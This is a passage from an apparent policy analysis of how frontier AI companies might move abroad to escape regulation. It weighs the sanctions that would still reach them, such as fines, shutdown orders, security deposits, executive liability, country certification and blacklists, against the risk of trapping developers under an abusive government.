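**Publicity** remains a sanction after a company moves, because investors and customers abroad can still read about its violations. But regulators often learn about violations from employees. California's SB 53 protects staff who report dangers, but a researcher who has moved to Singapore may have to rely on Singapore's law for protection.

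**Fines** are harder to collect from a company that has moved its seat and left only a sales office with little money. Courts rarely enforce another country's fines, which is why Clearview AI could ignore its European ones. A developer with customers is more exposed, because regulators can often get a court to order those who owe it money to pay the regulator instead. If the developer from the earlier example bills its European customers $10 billion a year and they take a month to pay, they owe it about $830 million at any time. That would cover more than half of the $1.5 billion fine, and officials could also look for other assets.

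**Personal liability** becomes uncertain when executives move abroad. Most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. If the United States made it a crime to defy an emergency order on AI and an executive's new country did not, that country would probably refuse to send him back. He would still have to avoid countries with a similar law.

**Shutdown orders** are the sanction least certain to work once the hardware has moved abroad. A court can still order managers in San Francisco to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi. This could work almost as well as cutting the power, provided the managers still control the machines. If the managers move abroad too, enforcing the order depends on the host government's help.

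**Supply cut-offs** also work against companies that a relocated developer would need. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A data-centre owner in Malaysia would have to weigh the rent from one relocated developer against the loss of future chips.

Combining moves weakens enforcement more than the table suggests. A developer that moved both its leaders and its hardware would escape most shutdown orders and much of the personal risk, though its former government could still fine it and ban its products. If it also gave up its customers and assets there, only publicity and the supply cut-off would remain, and few governments can cut off supplies.

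### Notice before a move

OpenAI has to notify California's attorney general before it moves its headquarters, and a law could require similar notice from every frontier developer. To protect workers, California already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice before moving most of an operation 100 miles or more away. A notice law for AI developers would have to cover moving research teams, control of model weights and large shares of computing capacity, because a developer can move all of these without moving its headquarters.

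Advance notice of a move gives officials time to go to court, inspect records or collect unpaid penalties. It does little to stop a developer from moving model weights, which it can copy in half an hour. A developer could also split a large move into several that each fall below the reporting threshold. Early notice could lead many employees to resign, or frighten customers, over a move that the company later abandons. A confidential filing would reduce that problem.

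American states could ask companies for notice of a move with less legal risk than they could forbid the move. The Constitution limits states' power to obstruct interstate commerce, so a California law that stopped a company from moving to Texas would probably fail in court.

### Financial security

A regulator can make fines collectable by requiring a deposit or a bank's guarantee before the developer starts work. A 1977 law similarly requires American mining companies to post a bond to cover the cost of restoring the land. They get the bond back when the work is done.

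In the earlier model, one firm left because leaving cost it 4 and complying would have cost 5. Suppose it had already deposited 2, which the regulator could keep toward any penalty the firm owed. Leaving would then cost 6, so the firm would comply. A deposit smaller than the penalty is enough if it raises the cost of leaving above the cost of complying.

The regulator must hold something it can cash. Some states let large coal companies promise to pay without setting money aside. When one of them, Alpha Natural Resources, went bankrupt in 2015, it had $411 million of such promises outstanding in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million.

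A security deposit costs a company money even if it never breaks a rule. If a developer pays 10 per cent a year for capital and earns 4 per cent on its deposit, a $1.5 billion deposit costs it $90 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but a new competitor might not, so the deposit should rise with the size of the company or the risk of its models.

A deposit held by the regulator does not deter a developer from leaving before it has broken any rule, because the regulator would have to return the money. It might even encourage a developer that expects stricter rules to leave early. The regulator could prevent this by keeping the deposit as a charge for leaving, but that would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

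### Duties on executives

SB 53's ordinary penalties apply to the company. A law could also require each developer to name an executive who is personally responsible for following its safety framework. Britain has had a similar system in banking since 2016. Senior managers have defined responsibilities, and regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry.

This would make relocation less useful, because reincorporating abroad does not change who made a decision. A ban could also affect an executive who lives abroad, if other countries recognised it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison and others with a ten-year ban from the industry. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and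 superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate and House versions are both in committee.

Heavy personal penalties may give executives a reason to live abroad from the start. They could also lead a company to appoint someone with little influence to take the blame, or discourage careful people from accepting the job. Requiring executives to take reasonable steps, and reserving prison for deliberate violations, would reduce these problems, though deliberate violations would be harder to prove.

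### Certifying countries

All these measures work better if a developer can't find a lenient country with good access to customers and chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforced them on its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and would not export AI chips to them.

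A developer that moved to an uncertified country would then lose many markets at once. Suppose the developer with $50 billion in revenue earns 80 per cent of it in certified countries, and serving those customers costs half of what they pay. Moving would cost it $20 billion a year in profit, four times as much as losing the EU alone.

Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States rates foreign governments against the organization's standards. From 2021 to 2023, American regulators judged Mexico's oversight inadequate and did not let Mexican airlines add routes to the United States. The airlines lost business because of their government's failings, however safe they were. A careful AI developer could likewise lose business because its government supervised developers poorly.

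The scheme's larger weakness is that other countries would find it very hard to decertify the United States. They rely on its models and chips, and it has already threatened to retaliate over much milder rules. Customs officials would also struggle to tell whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. The scheme could probably keep a small country from becoming a haven, but governing the countries where frontier developers are now would be harder.

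### Mutual recognition

Governments could instead agree to accept each other's inspections. The EU and the United States do this for many drug factories, so inspectors from both don't have to visit the same plant. For an AI developer, one audit that several governments accept would lower the cost of complying and weaken the reason to leave.

CSIS found that American state bills and international approaches, including the EU's, all require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. But the American bills define catastrophic risk by large numbers of deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An American audit could therefore miss risks that European law requires a developer to address.

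Recognition can also make relocation more attractive. If every member accepts every other member's approval, a developer can move to the most lenient one and keep all its customers. To prevent this, members would need a common minimum standard and a way to suspend a regulator that stopped enforcing it.

### Blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, shows how governments can pressure a lenient country without a treaty. It evaluates countries' anti-money-laundering rules and publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix serious weaknesses, while the blacklist contains the few the FATF considers most dangerous, such as Iran and North Korea. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks check transactions with listed countries more carefully, and some stop doing business there.

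In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates, where Binance's founder lived, was on the grey list from 2022 to 2024 and tightened its rules to get off it. An AI blacklist would need cloud companies and chip suppliers to act on it, as banks do in finance.

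Listed countries can change their laws without enforcing them, as the tax havens did when they met their 2009 target partly by signing treaties with each other. Blacklisting also harms people who had no part in the decision, such as families who depend on money from relatives abroad. And governments find it easier to list a weak country than a powerful one. Punishing Malta for hosting a developer while ignoring the same conduct in the United States would look like protection for American companies.

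### Trapping firms under an abusive government

A company sometimes has a good reason to leave a country. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving or protesting, and that being able to leave can make their protests more effective. A government has less reason to listen to a developer's objections to an abusive order if the developer can't leave.

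The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models shows that this danger is real. Officials labelled the company a supply chain risk. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge, who ruled for Anthropic, called the government's supporting record "slim". But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington found in the parallel case that the Secretary of Defense had acted reasonably and had not violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

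Every measure that makes it harder for a developer to leave would have strengthened the government in that dispute. Officials could have threatened to keep a deposit, used advance notice of a move to freeze assets, or prosecuted executives who resisted.

A law could give developers some protection by requiring a judge's approval before officials kept a deposit or blocked a move, and by letting a developer leave once it had paid what it owed. But approval takes time, and the FRONTIER Act puts speed first. Under the Act, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could ask for a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it. Anthropic's draft would make the department persuade a judge first, which protects companies better but could leave a dangerous model running in the meantime.

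Unlike the national measures, jurisdictional certification would let a developer leave an abusive government for any other certified country and keep its customers and chips, while still requiring it to follow the same minimum safety rules. For an American developer, this would work only if the United States agreed not to use its export controls to stop the move.
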